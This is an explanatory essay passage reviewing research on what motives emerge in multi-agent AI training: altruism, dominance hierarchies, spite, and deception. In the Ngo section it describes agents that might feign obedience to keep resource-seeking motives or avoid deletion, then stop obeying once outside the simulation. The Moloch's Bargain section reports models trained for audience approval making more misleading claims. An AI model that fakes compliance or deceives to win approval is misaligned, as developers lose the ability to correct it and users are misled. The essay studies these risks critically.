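Altruism is harder to explain than fear because it benefits someone else. *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024) studies it in a grid world with up to 2,500 agents. Each agent starts with 65 units of energy and loses 0.1 per step, plus 1 for any action other than resting, so a newborn that acts on every step starves after about 60 steps unless it gets food. It can't reproduce until it is 100 steps old. Offspring appear in the nearest empty square, so an agent that feeds a neighbour is often helping a relative.

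According to the paper's title, altruistic feeding emerged through this kind of kin selection. However, offspring inherited their parents' network weights with random changes, so evolution could shape the behaviour without first producing a reward for helping. The feeding's altruistic effects therefore don't show whether the agents had a motive to help.

In *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) let the agents' motives evolve by combining reinforcement learning with simulated natural selection in two social dilemmas. Cooperative tendencies evolved when the researchers structured the selection appropriately. This goes further than giving agents a dislike of inequality or a reward based on relatedness, because the researchers didn't write the unselfish motive, although they designed the selection process that favoured it.

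### A pecking order without a desire for rank

In many species, two animals that compete repeatedly settle into a dominance relationship, in which one usually attacks and the other gives way. Together, these relationships form the group's dominance hierarchy, or pecking order. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning could produce such a hierarchy.

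The researchers trained 300 separate populations of six agents. In each episode, the program paired the agents at random, and each pair played one round of Chicken. Each agent observed only its opponent's number, then chose to play hawk (attack) or dove (give way). The table shows its reward.

| | Opponent plays dove | Opponent plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays dove | 0 | −2 |
| Agent plays hawk | 5 | −10 |

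These rewards explain why equal opponents become unequal. If the opponent plays hawk with probability *p*, an agent earns −2*p* on average as a dove and 5 − 15*p* as a hawk. The two are equal when *p* is 5/13, or about 38%. An agent does better to give way if its opponent attacks more often than that, and to attack if its opponent attacks less often. A small initial difference between two agents therefore tends to grow until one always attacks and the other always gives way.

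Six agents form 15 pairs, so there are 2^15, or 32,768, possible hierarchies. Only 720 of these are linear, meaning they contain no cycles in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. The 300 populations produced 248 different hierarchies, and only 17 of those contained a cycle. If each pair had settled its relationship by an independent coin toss, about 98% of the hierarchies would have contained one. Agents that became aggressive towards one opponent probably tended to attack others too. Chance seems to have determined which agent ended up on top.

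The agents' dominance relationships depended on recognizing opponents. The relationships weakened when Rachum and colleagues replaced more of the opponents' identifying numbers with random ones. Experienced agents could also pass on a hierarchy. When four untrained agents joined two experienced ones, the untrained agents reproduced a median of 80% of the original relationships among their four positions, compared with 50% by chance. The experienced agents responded to the numbers, so they treated an untrained agent numbered 3 as they had treated the previous number 3.

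Rachum and colleagues compared the results with those of real hens and mice. In both the mice and the agents, cycles were least common at the top and bottom of the hierarchy. However, the researchers chose the agents' learning rate to make the match with the mice as close as possible, which weakens the comparison.

The agents learned the hierarchy without being rewarded for rank, but the game made some inequality likely. If agents had lost 1 point in a fight instead of 10, attacking would always have been the better choice, and every agent would have learned to attack. The experiment gave no evidence that the agents wanted to rise in rank. A low-ranking agent gave way because it then lost 2 points instead of 10, and it had no reason to value rank in any other situation.

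### Motives that might survive further training

We can explain the agents' behaviour in hide-and-seek and Chicken without attributing lasting motives to them. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argues in his essay series *Shaping safer goals* (2020) that this might change in richer worlds. If a large population of agents were rewarded for gathering virtual food, they might learn to work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate and form coalitions to get more of it. Most of this behaviour would come from the agents' interactions with one another, and a different reward could have produced much the same behaviour.

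Ngo compares this training with human evolution. Our ancestors evolved memory, abstract thought and social understanding over a very long period, and a modern person needs only a few years to learn a job that didn't exist then. A capable agent might likewise need only brief extra training (fine-tuning) for a new task. But such brief training might leave its older motives unchanged.

Ngo gives the example of an agent that learned to amass resources during its long early training. Developers then train it to run a company without hoarding anything for itself. The agent could lose its old motive, or work out that obeying for now is the best way to gain more resources later. Ngo thinks the second outcome is more likely because it takes only one more inference, whereas the first requires removing a motive that training has reinforced many times. He expects motives to be especially persistent if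 they were useful in nearly every situation, as gathering resources and building coalitions would be.

As a remedy, Ngo suggests training agents to obey human instructions while the agents are still in the simulated world. Obeying would bring large rewards, and disobeying large penalties. Many of the instructions would conflict with the agents' existing motives, so that pursuing those motives would no longer earn the reward.

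One reader replied that the remedy could fail in the same way as the fine-tuning. An agent that already cares about survival and resources may learn that following instructions helps it survive and gain resources, and never value obedience for its own sake. Another reader pointed out that an agent might obey because it expects developers to delete it otherwise, and then stop obeying once it leaves the simulation.

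Ngo replied to the first objection that timing should matter. Obedience training might begin 20% of the way through an agent's development, and training to run a company after 99%. The instructions could also oppose the agent's initial motives, which would be much harder to arrange in an ordinary job. He agreed that the problem remained a concern, and he describes all the techniques in the series as speculative.

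The reply about timing is reasonable, but an agent that understands why it is earning rewards can follow even an unwelcome instruction as a means to something else. It would then behave the same way whether or not it valued obedience, which is the same difficulty we met with the hider's reasons for building a fort.

The evidence on whether motives persist is indirect. In the Go experiments, KataGo learned from further training to resist particular attacks but kept the general weakness. Extra training therefore doesn't always replace what earlier training produced, though in this case what persisted was a mistake rather than a motive. The hide-and-seek agents failed to reuse even a skill they had practised in millions of games, and a motive that depended as closely on one game might not survive a move to another. Ngo's argument concerns much more general agents, so neither result tests it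 directly.

### Deception, aggression and spite

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) raises the related concern that competition may select for undesirable dispositions, such as deception, aggression or spite. Dan Hendrycks argues more broadly in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that companies and armed forces will keep and copy the systems that help them compete, so selfish or deceptive systems may spread even if nobody intends it. In his argument, developers and users do the selecting, and the systems need never train against each other.

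Competition can produce aggressive behaviour. Agents in Gathering and in Perolat's orchard learned to attack one another, which brought them more apples. The Gathering agents attacked less when apples were plentiful. Aggression that depends so much on the payoff is a learned tactic. To show an aggressive disposition, an agent would have to stay aggressive in other games, including ones where attacking doesn't help.

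Spite means harming someone else at a loss to oneself. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to take 3 points from a rival. If training rewards the agent for its own points, it discourages this action. If training instead rewards the difference between the two scores, the action gains the agent 2 points, so training encourages it. Spite also helps an agent if the program copies whichever of the two has the higher score. Competition therefore favours spite when success depends on finishing ahead of others, as it always does in a zero-sum game.

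An agent trained this way might carry the habit into situations where both sides could gain, but experiments on language models have not shown this so far. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, a model trained with SPIRAL's method did slightly better than the untrained model when several copies collaborated on problems. However, the tests measured correct answers, so they could have missed a change in how the copies treated each other.

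Poker also rewards bluffing, since a player with the weakest card can win if the opponent folds. Bluffing is legitimate in poker, and a model that learns it might remain honest elsewhere, but SPIRAL's benchmarks didn't measure honesty.

### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for such side effects in language models trained to win over an audience. They trained two models with about 8 billion weights each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks: writing sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates, and social-media posts about real news stories.

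The training had four steps:

1. The model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or story.
2. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 audience members with different life histories. Each gave its thoughts and chose the message it preferred.
3. The researchers kept the message that most of the audience preferred and discarded the other.
4. They trained the model to reproduce the winning message and the reasoning behind it.

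In a second version of the method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou compared each trained model with its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories per task. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for harmful content, and the table shows how often it found any before and after training with the audience's comments.

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
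|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in social-media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten comparisons, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't include the material. In another, it reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news story gave the toll as at least 78. The exception was Llama's social-media posts, in which disinformation became less common.

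The paper's headline figures are harder to interpret. The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. The 6.3% means that a trained Llama model won 56.3% of comparisons with the untrained one, 6.3 points above an even split. No actual sales took place. In that run, misleading claims rose by only 5.7%. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more misleading pitches in 1,024.

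The election figures combine results from two models. The 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama, while the increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism come from a Qwen run in which votes rose by only 2.4 points. The social-media figures all come from a single run, in which Qwen gained 7.5 points and its disinformation rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of life history. Misleading sales claims and populism increased again, by 18.0% and 19.3% on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%. Disinformation on social media rose by 77.4% for one version of Qwen but fell in the other three cases. El and Zou conclude that only the results for populism and misleading sales claims held up with both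 audiences.

People preferred the sales pitches of one trained Llama model in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This shows that the training made the pitches more appealing to people, but not that misleading claims were the reason. Qwen's sales results suggest that misleading claims can increase without making pitches more successful. In one run, its misleading claims rose by 57.1% while its win rate barely changed, from 50% to 50.08%. People checked GPT-4o's judgements on only small samples, agreeing with it on 18 of 20 examples for four of the behaviours and on 16 of 20 for unsafe encouragement.

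The study supports a limited version of Hammond and colleagues' concern, since training a model to win approval can make it less truthful at the same task. But only two messages from the same model competed, and no rival learned to respond to it. A single writer trained to please an audience might also become less truthful. The study also doesn't show that the models are disposed to deceive, because it tested each one only on the kind of message it had learned to write.

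Market competition could still matter in the way Hendrycks describes. If companies choose whichever model sells most, they may unknowingly choose a less truthful one. El and Zou note that real customers might counteract this because they have outside knowledge and can penalise false claims, while the simulated audience had little way to check them.

### Cooperative pressures and the designers' control

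Interaction can also favour better behaviour. In McNally and colleagues' simulations, players that reciprocated cooperation could spread. El and Zou cite studies in which repeated interaction between language models led to cooperation and social norms. A developer who wants agents that keep agreements could therefore train them with partners that remember past behaviour and can refuse to deal with cheats.

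Such training has the same limits as competitive training. An agent that reciprocates may cooperate only because its partners would otherwise retaliate, and it may exploit a partner that can't retaliate. Cooperation also collapsed repeatedly in McNally and colleagues' simulations.

Unlike evolution, designers can choose the reward, the partners and the length of training, and they can change one of these while keeping everything else the same. In Rachum and colleagues' experiment, hiding the opponents' numbers weakened the hierarchy. In Hughes and colleagues' river-cleaning game, a reward term for guilt made some agents clean for the benefit of others.

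Designers choose the reward, but it doesn't fully determine what an agent learns. The hide-and-seek agents, for example, learned to exploit errors in the simulated physics. Designers can also test copies of an agent saved throughout training, as Baker and colleagues did for memory and building skills. Similar tests for aggression or honesty could show when an unwanted tendency first appeared, and the designers could then return to an earlier copy and change the training from there.
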